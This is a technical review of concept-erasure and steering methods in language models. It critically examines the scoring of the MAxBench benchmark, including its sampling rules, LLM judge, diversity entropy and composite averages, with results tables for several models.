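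The choice of eraser can change the conclusion about the model. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment for part of speech, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. *LEACE* also removed part of speech from every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. SAL, an older linear method, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequency. Both methods can guarantee that linear probes find nothing, so both would pass a test for residue, and SAL's extra damage would go undetected.

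### Scoring completeness and selectivity together

Deleting the whole activation would also pass a removal test, so Canby, Davies and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity in one score in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree in number with "boy", not "keys". They intervened on the subject's number, then used separate validation probes to read the number of each noun from the edited activation. They had trained these probes on other sentences, selected so that neither noun's number was a clue to the other's.

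Their definition of completeness depends on the kind of intervention. After a removal, the validation probe should find all k values equally likely. After a counterfactual intervention, which replaces the value with another, the probe should be certain of the new value:

completeness after removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P, uniform)

completeness after replacement = 1 − δ(P, new value)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P′ after, P′ before) / m

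reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here P is the probe's distribution for the target property and P′ is its distribution for the other property. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and m is the largest possible distance from the starting distribution.

If the probe still gives the subject an 80% chance of being singular after removal, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, δ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is then 0.53. It is low if either part is low, so a removal that changes nothing scores badly despite perfect selectivity.

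Canby and colleagues compared six methods. INLP and RLACE, which finds the subspace through a contest between a projection and a classifier, remove the property. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but pushes the activation to the other side of each boundary. The last three methods are non-linear and adjust the activation, within a set limit, to make a neural probe predict the new value. These are the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

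| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

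No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The researchers suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers, so evidence of linear representations from the last layer may not apply to earlier ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

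AlterRep can get a perfect score even if its directions don't contain the whole concept, because a large enough push along one direction can make the probe predict the new value with near certainty while an intact copy of the old one remains elsewhere. The low scores for INLP and RLACE are also ambiguous, because the validation probes were trained only on activations that contain grammatical number. If a probe predicted "singular" with 90% confidence for every edited activation, completeness would be only 0.2, although the predictions would contain no information about the original subject. Canby and colleagues think this mismatch between the training activations and the edited ones probably explains the low scores.

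The probes were not retrained because the aim was to find out what the unchanged model could still use, whereas a retrained probe tests whether any trace of the concept remains. The scores also depend on the kind of probe. INLP and RLACE scored as more complete and less selective with linear validation probes than with neural ones.

More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their score. However, the comparison favours replacement, because a perfect replacement should make BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, while a perfect removal should make it choose at random.

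### Why a deleted concept can come back

Later layers can rebuild a concept from whatever the removal left behind. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have used non-linear traces of the concept, or the special marker tokens that the researchers had not edited. If researchers edit only one word's activation, attention can also copy the concept back from other words. To stop later layers from restoring the concept, *LEACE* starts by editing the first layer's activations, then computes the next layer from the result and fits a new edit there.

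Residue can also come from other concepts. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a model in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* in which one axis holds a verb's number and the other holds its identity. In the model's text, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the first axis correctly removes the model's representation of number, but number can still be predicted from the verb's identity. If 70% of the verbs are singular, the second axis carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the information there is about it. Passing the removal test would require deleting the verb's identity as well.

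To break the correlation before measuring, they combine the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another, drawn independently. They then measure information with the model's own next-word probabilities instead of a probe. "Erasure" requires that the part outside the subspace carry almost no information about the concept, and "encapsulation" requires that the part inside carry almost all of it. "Stability" requires that other information be preserved outside the subspace, and "containment" requires that it stay out of the subspace. For English verb number, a single LEACE direction held a large share of the information about the concept. A drawback of the method is that many of the combined activations would never occur in real text.

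### Removal and MAxBench

MAxBench samples only from inside a representation, so it can't check whether anything specific to the concept lies outside, which its own ideal rules out. A removal test would not be straightforward to add. MAxBench recovers the concept of countries from prompts such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". After researchers delete the subspace for countries, the activation may still represent the pyramid, from which a probe can infer Egypt. The ideal seems to allow such clues because they aren't specific to the concept, but an ordinary probe can't distinguish them from a second copy of the country information.

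The number of directions is another obstacle. Hiding 50 animals from every linear probe could take up to 49 directions, and Appapogu and colleagues tested subspaces with at most 16. Sampling from such a subspace might produce a wide range of animals, even though a probe could still tell many of them apart after the subspace is removed. A subspace with the right directions but a badly placed offset would also pass the removal test, because the offset doesn't affect a new probe's accuracy after removal. Points sampled from that subspace might not make the model write about animals at all.

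## How MAxBench scores a representation by sampling from it

MAxBench tests a concept representation by drawing points from it, steering a model with each point, and rating what the model writes. The test requires only a way to draw points, so researchers can apply it to planes, clouds and curves. Three of MAxBench's four ratings come from AxBench, an older benchmark for concepts that a text either contains or doesn't.

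### AxBench and its three ratings

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and finetuning, the ordinary ways of controlling a language model. It starts from a list of concepts described in plain language, and a language model writes training and test texts for each. In the detection test, a method scores each text for the concept, and the researchers compare these scores with the known labels. In the steering test, the method changes the model's activations while the model answers an ordinary instruction, and a second language model, the judge, rates the answer.

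The judge gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

AxBench score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, less than their ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. So a model scores 0 if it only repeats "dog" or if it answers fluently without mentioning a dog.

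Prompting steered better than any method that changed activations, and finetuning came second. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection, while SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from answers with and without the concept and uses it for both tasks, where it was competitive.

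These ratings can't measure coverage, because a model that mentions a dog in every answer can still get full marks for animals.

### Concepts with some values left out

MAxBench covers six concepts. Animals, countries, vehicles and plants have categories with several members each, while days and years are ordered but have no categories. For each member, Appapogu and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 sentences that end with its name, such as "The crop most associated with Popeye gaining strength is spinach." They removed the last word and recorded the activation at the token before it.

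At that token, the model hasn't yet processed "spinach", so the activation encodes what the model is about to generate. This suits a steering test because Arad and colleagues found that features that detect a concept often fail to make the model produce it.

However, the model may be about to write something else. In Gemma-3-1B, the intended word was the most likely continuation for only 46.5% of the animal sentences and 40.3% of the plant sentences. For Gemma-3-27B, both figures were about 82%. Some of the small model's "beaver" activations come from sentences it would have finished differently, which makes the average for beavers less accurate. The average for all animals should be less affected if the model's wrong predictions are mostly other animals.

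No dataset lists every animal, so a good recovery method should find a shape that also contains animals missing from its data. Appapogu and colleagues therefore recover each hierarchical concept from ten incomplete versions of its data. Five leave out a whole category, such as birds, and five leave out random members across the categories. For days and years, the incomplete versions leave out random values. The published scores are averages over these versions.

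MAxBench also counts the unseen values in the steered text, but it defines "unseen" in two ways. In the paper's main text, a value is unseen if it is missing from the version of the data that the method learned from, while in an appendix it must be missing from the full dataset. If a version leaves out owls and the model then writes about one, the owl counts as unseen under the first definition but not the second.

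### Choosing a size and selecting features

The researchers apply ten recovery methods at one fairly late layer of each model, such as layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the layers partly because public SAEs exist for them. For methods that return several directions, they run each method with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 directions.

For each concept, the main results show each method at the size with the highest mean MAxBench score. Multidimensional methods can be tried at several sizes, so they have more chances at a good score than a single direction, which has only one. If the researchers chose the size using the test prompts, as the captions seem to imply, this gives multidimensional methods a small advantage.

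For an SAE, the researchers must first decide which features belong to the concept. They set a threshold on a feature's activity, treat everything above it as a "yes", and compare the answers with the labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. If a feature is active for 80 of 100 animal sentences and 10 of 100 others, the coefficient is (7,200 − 200)/9,950, or 0.70. For each feature, the researchers try nine thresholds and keep the best result.

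For the mixture of factor analysers, MAxBench computes how strongly an activation belongs to each of 9,000 regions. For each region, it averages this over the activations with the concept and subtracts the average over those without it. It then keeps the region with the largest difference.

### Drawing points

To draw a point from a flat shape, the researchers pick random coefficients and add the offset:

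p = Lz + b, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each of the k coefficients in z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. According to *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, sampling this way can steer a model towards diverse behaviours related to one concept, unlike one-dimensional steering.

The coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive, so if the offset is zero, the points p and −p are equally likely. If a single direction points from texts without animals to texts with them, half of the samples would then push the model away from animals. Someone who steers with a direction would normally use only the positive side, so the procedure as described seems to put single directions at a disadvantage. It also gives SAE features negative coefficients, although their activations in the SAE are never negative.

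Exclusivity requires every point of a representation to yield the concept, so a test of the whole line has to include its negative half. But researchers who steer with a direction are making a claim about a half-line, and MAxBench doesn't test that claim.

For a curve, the researchers draw a number s uniformly between 0 and K, where K is the number of values. The whole part of s determines the segment, and the fraction determines the position along it. If Monday is 0, then s = 2.4 falls between Wednesday and Thursday. The curve for days of the week includes a segment from Sunday back to Monday. Almost every sample lies between two days, so a representation with seven separate states could still score well if the model treats each sample as one of the neighbouring days.

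As a control, Appapogu and colleagues draw points around the concept's mean in every direction instead of only along the recovered ones. This isotropic baseline shows how much of a score comes from the offset alone.

### How far from the offset to sample

A flat shape extends forever, so the researchers have to choose the spread σ. They record a model's activations at the last token of 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of prompts for evaluating chat models. They treat lengths between that of the shortest activation (r_min) and that of the longest (r_max) as realistic.

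MAxBench then tries ten values of σ, spaced logarithmically from r_min to r_max. For each value, it draws 500 points and counts how many have a length within the realistic range. It keeps the σ that puts the most points in that range, or the largest of the tied values if there is a tie. Each combination of method and number of directions gets its own σ.

Even the smallest candidate σ may be too large when the subspace has many directions. A sample with k random coefficients of standard deviation σ typically lies σ√k from the offset. Suppose real activations have lengths between 50 and 150, the offset has length 100 and is perpendicular to the subspace, and the smallest candidate σ is 50. With four directions, a typical sample lies 100 units from the offset and has a length of √(100² + 100²), or 141, which is within the range. With sixteen directions, it lies 200 units from the offset and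 has a length of 224, so nearly every sample would be too long.

Lengths may vary more in real models, which would make the problem milder. Even in the four-direction example, though, the typical sample is as far from the concept's mean as the mean is from the origin. The procedure checks only a point's length, not whether real activations for the concept occur near it, so a point can pass and still be unnatural.

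### Steering with a sampled point

The researchers steer by interpolation, h′ = (1 − α)h + αs, where s is now the sampled point. They choose α by trying several values on five validation prompts, then test on five others. During generation, α shrinks exponentially with each token. If it started at 0.8 and halved each time, it would be 0.4 at the second token and 0.05 at the fifth. The sampled point therefore mainly affects the opening words, and the model continues from them with little further steering.

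Adding a multiple of a direction to the activation is a more common way to steer, but Appapogu and colleagues found that it often made the model name the same few members of the concept, so they use the interpolation for single directions too. Because this form of steering is unusual, their scores for difference in means and ReFT-r1 aren't directly comparable with those in *AxBench*.

MAxBench draws 30 points for each of five test prompts and generates one answer per point, so each score is based on 150 answers. The reported spread covers variation between versions of the data but not the choice of prompts. Five prompts is a small number, and a different five might suit some concepts better.

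### What the concept rating captures

A second model, Qwen-3.6-27B, rates every answer from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction-following. If the concept is animals, an answer that uses an animal word literally gets a concept score of 2. An answer that mentions a car called a Jaguar or a team called the Wolves gets 1, and an answer without any animal word gets 0.

Appapogu and colleagues treat the average concept rating as a measure of exclusivity, but it doesn't measure changes to other concepts, such as a switch to the past tense. Such a change would lower the other ratings only if it made the answer less fluent or made it follow the instruction less closely. The score is therefore much less strict than their informal definition of exclusivity, under which the representation must contain no unrelated information.

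The rating is also lenient about loosely related words. The vehicle rubric gives 2 points each for "road", "traffic" and "commute", the plant rubric does the same for "garden" and "forest", and the country rubric for "national" and "border". Many of these words could appear in an ordinary answer without steering, and the results have no row for the unsteered model.

One control gives a rough idea of this background rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, steering with representations built from the model's token embeddings barely disturbed the text, with ratings of 1.75 for both fluency and instruction-following, and the concept rating was 0.22. If steering raised the concept rating at all, the background rate averaged over the concepts must be below 0.22, though it probably differs between concepts.

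The instruction rating is also lenient. The judge checks whether the text could be the beginning of the requested answer and ignores wrong facts and missing details, so an answer doesn't lose points just because steering put an animal into a recipe. The fluency rubric is stricter and gives 0 to any answer that strings together three or more unconnected names. Without that rule, a bare list of animals would earn full marks for the concept and raise the diversity score.

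### Measuring coverage with entropy

The diversity score measures coverage. The judge lists every mention of the concept in the 150 answers and assigns each mention to a category if the concept has categories. The researchers then use Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the mentions are spread. Entropy is zero when all mentions are the same and highest when every possibility is equally common.

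For the individual members, such as lion or eagle, the formula is

D_inst = −Σ p(u) log p(u) / log Z

where p(u) is the share of mentions that name the member u. If the complete list of members is known and shorter than 150, Z is its length. Otherwise Z is 150, the number of answers.

For the categories, it is

D_cat = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log(K + 1)

where K is the number of categories and the extra one is "other". The diversity score is the sum of the two and normally lies between 0 and 2. Days and years have no categories, so their score is twice D_inst.

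Suppose the 150 answers contained only four mentions: two lions, an eagle and a shark. Each animal belongs to a different category, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for both members and categories, and the entropy is 1.04 in both cases. Dividing by log 150 = 5.01 gives an instance diversity of 0.21. There are six animal categories and "other", so dividing by log 7 = 1.95 gives a category diversity of 0.53, and the total is 0.74.

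Forty different mentions give an instance diversity of log 40 / log 150, or 0.74. Because of the logarithm, twenty different mentions still score 0.60 and eighty score 0.87. An even spread over the six animal categories gives a category diversity of log 6 / log 7, or 0.92. For this score to reach 1, one mention in seven would have to be of something outside the six categories, such as a dragon.

Missing an entire category lowers category diversity only slightly. If the answers never mention a bird but cover the other five categories evenly, the category diversity is log 5 / log 7 = 0.83, only 0.09 less than with birds. On data with a category left out, a method that never recovers the missing category can therefore still score well, so the count of unseen values is more informative.

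Entropy is also higher when mentions are spread evenly, which isn't quite the same as capturing the whole concept. A model probably writes "dog" far more often than "axolotl" when it mentions animals, and a representation that reproduced those frequencies would score lower than one that produced both equally often. The score also depends on how the researchers sample, since a larger σ or another distribution of coefficients could change the spread of mentions even if the recovered plane stayed the same.

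For days of the week, Z should be 7, but the judge also has to list words such as "weekday" and "weekend". An even spread over the seven days and these two words would give log 9 / log 7 = 1.13, above the supposed maximum of 1, unless the researchers discard such words before computing the score.

### High diversity with few mentions

The shares in both formulas are shares of the mentions, not of the answers, so answers that don't mention the concept have no effect on the entropy. If only six answers out of 150 mentioned an animal, one from each category, category diversity would still be 0.92 and instance diversity would be 0.36, for a total of 1.28 out of 2.

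The published results include such cases. On Gemma-3-1B, the single difference-in-means direction has a concept rating of only 0.63 but a diversity score of 1.42. Its instance diversity is 0.67, which a concept with Z = 150 could reach with as few as 29 different mentions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the isotropic baseline has a concept rating of 0.17 but a diversity score of 0.99. Its fluency is also poor, at 0.64, so most of its answers are neither about the concept nor readable.

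Diversity alone is therefore weak evidence of coverage. It is informative when the concept rating is also high, so MAxBench combines the two in one score.

The gap between the two ratings widens because they use different standards for counting a word. For diversity, the judge is told to extract animal words even when they refer to something else, so the programming language Python counts as a snake and a Jaguar car as a big cat. Such words get only 1 point in the concept rating, but they allow a text about programming to add to the diversity score.

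Appapogu and colleagues measured how much the ratings overlap by computing rank correlations across the steered outputs from all models, methods and concepts. The concept rating was somewhat correlated with both kinds of diversity. They had expected this, since diversity can reach its maximum only if the answers mention the concept. The formula for instance diversity partly accounts for the correlation, because M mentions can't score more than log M / log 150. Category diversity can reach its maximum with just seven mentions.

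The concept rating was negatively correlated with the instruction-following rating, which suggests that pushing the model more strongly towards the concept makes it harder for the model to answer the question. Fluency correlated weakly with the other ratings. The four ratings therefore aren't redundant, but low correlation can't show that each one measures what its name suggests.

### Two composites that seem to follow different rules

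The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four ratings:

MAxBench score = 4 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/diversity)

Appapogu and colleagues also report the three-part AxBench score for their own outputs. The two scores appear side by side, but the published averages suggest that the researchers computed them differently.

For the single difference-in-means direction on Gemma-3-1B, the average ratings are 0.63 for the concept, 1.33 for fluency and 1.42 for instruction-following. Their harmonic mean is

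3 / (1/0.63 + 1/1.33 + 1/1.42) = 0.99

but the reported AxBench score is 0.41. Adding the diversity score of 1.42 gives a four-part mean of 1.07, close to the reported MAxBench score of 1.04. Other methods on the same model show the same pattern:

| Method | AxBench score from the averages | AxBench score as reported | MAxBench score from the averages | MAxBench score as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
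| Difference in means, one direction | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| SAE features | 1.01 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 1.15 | 0.61 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Difference in means, subspace | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

A likely explanation is that the researchers computed the AxBench score for each answer and then averaged the scores, but for the MAxBench score they averaged the ratings first. An answer that doesn't mention the concept gets an AxBench score of 0, however fluent it is. If 31.5% of the answers earned 2 points for the concept and the rest earned 0, the average concept rating would be 0.63. If those 31.5% had average fluency and instruction-following, the average AxBench score could be at most about 0.48, which is near the reported 0.41.

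Variation across concepts and data versions can't easily explain the gap. The concept rating for the single direction has a standard deviation of 0.20. If it were 0.43 in half of the cases and 0.83 in the other half, with the other ratings fixed, the three-part score would average 0.96, far above 0.41. The four-part score would average 1.04, exactly as reported.

This is an inference from published averages, and only the benchmark's code could confirm it. An appendix caption supports it, describing the MAxBench score as the harmonic mean "taken directly over" the four ratings. The inference also fits the fact that diversity is a property of the whole set of answers, so the researchers couldn't easily have included it in a per-answer score.

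If the inference is right, the MAxBench score can reward a method that never produces a good answer. Suppose half of the answers are gibberish about animals and the other half are fluent but mention none. The average ratings for concept and fluency are both 1, although no answer succeeds at both. With 1.5 for instruction-following and diversity, the MAxBench score is

4 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5) = 1.2

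which is higher than the single direction's 1.04. The per-answer AxBench score would be 0. The AxBench score is thus the better check on whether the individual answers are usable, and the MAxBench score adds information about their range. A higher MAxBench than AxBench score for the same method shouldn't be read as an effect of diversity, since most of the difference comes from the order of averaging.

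Appapogu and colleagues also ran their procedure on random everyday nouns, such as "door", "rain" and "bread", which shouldn't share a low-dimensional shape. They expected low scores that rise as the subspace gains directions, and found this on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concepts scored lower than the random nouns. The researchers suggest that they may not have tested the right shape for those concepts, or that the methods may have failed to find it. It is also possible that everyday nouns are easy to elicit because ordinary text already contains them, in which case the control would be less informative about geometry.

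### How far to trust the judge

All four ratings come from one language model, Qwen-3.6-27B. Appapogu and colleagues warn that such judges don't always agree with people, but they don't report how often Qwen agrees with people on their outputs. *AxBench* used a different judge, GPT-4o mini, so any agreement between that judge and people may not hold for Qwen.

The judge should rarely make a mistake about whether a sentence contains the word "wolf". Deciding whether an answer has one local defect (1 point for fluency) or a garbled opening (0 points) is harder, and a person might well disagree with its decision.

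When listing mentions, the judge is told to use the same name for an animal every time, but it reads one sentence at a time and can't look up the name it used before. If twenty animals each appeared twice under two slightly different names, they would count as forty, and the instance diversity would rise from 0.60 to 0.74. Some splitting is deliberate, such as counting a labrador separately from a dog.

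The judge's errors matter more for weak methods, because a harmonic mean depends most on its lowest rating. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives 2 points instead of 0 for the concept in 5% of the answers, which raises the average concept rating by 0.1. On Gemma-3-1B, the MAxBench score computed from the averages then rises by about 0.07 for the single difference-in-means direction, but by only about 0.02 for the difference-in-means subspace.

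Even a change of 0.02 could alter the order of the best methods. The five affine methods on that model all score between 1.54 and 1.59, so a judge that scored one method's style of answer slightly higher could put that method first. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the four models under test. Ratings by people, or by a second judge from another family, could help show whether the judge is biased towards text from its own family.

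## What MAxBench found about directions, subspaces and manifolds

On MAxBench, flat regions centred on a concept's average activation usually steer a model much better than single directions. Most of this advantage seems to come from where the regions are centred, and some may come from how the benchmark samples directions. On the three larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt scores higher on average than any of the ten recovery methods.

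### Scores on four models

Appapogu and colleagues report scores between 0 and 2, averaged over the six concepts and the incomplete versions of each concept's data. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across these cases. The Schatten probe is a linear probe with a training penalty that keeps the number of directions in its weights low.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
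|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Affine subspaces* | | | | |
| Difference in means, pairwise | 1.59 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.24 | 1.22 ± 0.47 | 1.26 ± 0.29 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.25 | 1.23 ± 0.45 | 1.25 ± 0.29 |
| PCA | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.44 ± 0.28 | 1.18 ± 0.48 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 ± 0.12 | 1.38 ± 0.31 | 1.21 ± 0.45 | 1.22 ± 0.32 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.33 | 1.17 ± 0.50 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
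| *Other shapes* | | | | |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.64 | 0.84 ± 0.44 | 1.30 ± 0.20 |
| SAE features | 0.99 ± 0.24 | 1.25 ± 0.19 | 1.12 ± 0.32 | 0.89 ± 0.31 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 ± 0.16 | 1.14 ± 0.22 | 1.10 ± 0.33 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 1.02 ± 0.24 | 0.78 ± 0.42 | 0.60 ± 0.36 |
| *Prompting and controls* | | | | |
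| Prompting | 0.98 ± 0.32 | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 1.71 ± 0.10 | 1.61 ± 0.10 |
| Isotropic | 1.39 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.51 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 0.31 ± 0.21 |
| Token embeddings | 1.15 ± 0.39 | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 1.00 ± 0.28 |

No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so all of these figures come from one team.

The affine methods score about 0.5 higher than the difference-in-means direction on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-4B, and 0.21 to 0.31 higher on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama-3.1-8B they score only 0.07 to 0.13 higher, a gap far smaller than their standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.50.

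The lead on Llama can be meaningful despite a large standard deviation, because the standard deviation includes the differences between easy and hard concepts. A method that scored 0.1 higher than another on every concept would clearly be better, however much the scores varied between concepts. For days of the week alone, the affine methods' standard deviations on Llama are at most 0.02.

However, days of the week also account for much of the affine methods' lead. On Llama, these methods score 1.75 to 1.81 for days, and the single direction scores 1.39. If all six concepts have equal weight in the average, the methods' average lead on the other five is between about 0 and 0.07. The same calculation gives a lead of at least 0.16 on each of the other models. For Llama, there is good evidence that a subspace steers better than a direction for days of the week, but little evidence that it does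 for the other five concepts on average.

The affine methods lead more clearly on Llama under the per-answer AxBench score, at 0.77 to 0.83 against 0.56. This score gives more weight to naming the concept, which the affine methods do more often (a concept rating of 0.88 to 0.95 against 0.67).

Appapogu and colleagues also conclude that affine subspaces have greater recall than directions, meaning better coverage. The diversity scores support this only weakly. The affine methods score 1.35 to 1.41 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.34 for the single direction, and 1.37 to 1.47 on Llama, compared with 1.39. Their lead is somewhat larger on the two smaller models, but never more than 0.16. Because the diversity score ignores answers that don't mention the concept, it may overrate the single direction, which produces more of those answers.

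The mixture of factor analysers had the most uneven results. It beat every affine method on Qwen but scored far below them on Llama and Gemma-3-27B. For days of the week, it scored 1.55 on Qwen and 0.32 on Llama. Shafran and colleagues report that their mixtures often steer better than SAEs, but in MAxBench this was true on only two of the four models. MAxBench keeps only one of the mixture's 9,000 regions, so the method probably does well when one region matches the concept and badly when the concept is spread over several.

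### Where the subspace is centred

Appapogu and colleagues tested each affine method with and without the offset. Both versions used the same directions, but the one with the offset sampled points around the concept's mean, and the one without it sampled around the origin. Sampling around the mean scored higher on all four models. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, which seems to be an earlier account of the same approach, had described the offset as optional.

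This result is unsurprising because all five methods learn their directions only from sentences about the concept. In pairwise difference in means, for example, subtracting one animal's average from another's cancels whatever all animals have in common, so that shared part remains only in the mean. Suppose every animal's activation lies on a ceiling five units above the floor. The differences between animals are then horizontal arrows, and without the offset, the samples lie on the floor, five units below the animals' activations.

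The mean also contains whatever the model's activations share regardless of topic. Steering towards a sampled point near the mean keeps this shared part, while steering towards a point near the origin weakens it. The offset may therefore help both by supplying the concept and by keeping the activation in a region the model normally uses.

The number of directions had much less effect. For the affine methods, scores were generally stable between 1 and 16 directions, with slight improvements for some concepts. An affine subspace with one direction is a line through the concept's mean, and it scored almost as well as the larger subspaces. The table's comparison of directions with subspaces therefore mostly compares shapes centred at the origin with shapes centred on the mean. SAE features, which MAxBench also centres at the origin, scored much closer to single directions than to affine subspaces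 on most models, even though the researchers used up to 16 features.

The stable scores also limit how much the multidimensional methods gain from being scored at their best size. If the scores at five sizes differed only by chance, the best would be about 1.2 standard deviations above their average. For the affine methods on days of the week, where the researchers tried only three sizes and the scores hardly vary, choosing the best size adds around 0.01. This choice can't explain a lead of 0.5, but it could explain part of the small lead on Llama.

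### What the isotropic control can show

The isotropic control, which keeps the concept's mean but not the recovered directions, scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, well above the single directions and only 0.15 to 0.20 below the affine methods. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that in this model, finding the centre may matter at least as much as finding the directions. They say this may indirectly support the view that a concept is a prototype, a typical point that its examples surround, rather than a direction.

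The control did badly on the other models, scoring 0.63, 0.32 and 0.31. The researchers infer that the mean alone may not be enough and that the recovered directions are also important.

The individual ratings suggest that the control failed in two ways. On Gemma-3-27B the text stayed readable, with a fluency rating of 1.62, but rarely mentioned the concept. On Llama and Qwen the text broke down, with fluency ratings of 0.64 and 0.27. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations, noise in every direction with a standard deviation of σ per coordinate has a typical length of 64σ. The paper doesn't state which σ the control used. If it was too large, the noise may have masked the effect of a good centre, and the low scores wouldn't be evidence that the recovered directions matter.

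A fairer control would replace the recovered directions with the same number of random ones and keep everything else the same. If random directions through the mean did as well as those from PCA, the recovered directions would contribute nothing. Researchers could also steer with the mean alone, without noise, to see how much of the diversity score comes from the shape, since the model may well name different animals even when it starts from the same point each time.

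The five affine methods score within 0.1 of one another on every model. All five use the same labelled activations and may return nearly the same subspace, so we can't conclude from their similar scores that the choice of directions is unimportant. Appapogu and colleagues don't report the angles between the subspaces.

### Whether the sampling rule penalises directions

The single directions may also have done badly because MAxBench samples them symmetrically around the origin, so about half of the samples point away from the concept. The published ratings allow a rough test of this explanation. Dropping the negative samples would at most double the average concept rating, and would do so if those samples never made the model write about the concept. The next table shows how doubling that rating would change the score of the difference-in-means direction if the other three ratings stayed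 the same. Its scores are calculated from the average ratings, so they differ somewhat from the published ones.

| Model | Concept rating of the direction | Its MAxBench score | Its score with the concept rating doubled | Affine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.63 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.55–1.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 1.33–1.38 |
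| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.31–1.35 |

At most, then, the sampling rule could account for the affine methods' entire lead on Gemma-3-27B and Llama, roughly three-quarters of it on Qwen, and a little over half of it on Gemma-3-1B. The true effect is probably smaller, because some answers from negative samples will have mentioned the concept by chance.

Other results fit this explanation without proving it. ReFT-r1 and SAE features have the same symmetry, and their average concept ratings are also below 1 on every model, as they would have to be if half of the samples never worked. But the affine methods, which don't have this problem, are also below 1 on Llama. The token-embedding control, which takes its representations from the model's input vectors and ignores context, matched or beat the difference-in-means direction on three of the four models. This makes it more plausible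 that something about the procedure lowered the direction's scores.

This explanation depends on the paper's description of the method, which includes the symmetric sampling rule but no correction for sign. If the benchmark's code flips or discards the negative samples, the explanation is wrong. Rerunning the single directions with only positive samples would show whether the explanation is right.

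A different steering procedure can change the order of the methods. In September 2025, Stanford NLP's AxBench steering leaderboard listed scores of 0.543 for ReFT-r1 and 0.239 for difference in means. On MAxBench, difference in means does better than ReFT-r1 on all four models. The two benchmarks use different concepts and models, so sampling may not be the only cause of the reversal, but a direction's score evidently depends on both how researchers find it and how they use it.

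### Splines and the days of the week

In their main comparison, Appapogu and colleagues fitted curves only to the days of the week, because the standard form of the method needs a complete, ordered set of values. One spline passes through all seven days, and another leaves some days out, as the data for the affine methods do.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
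| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
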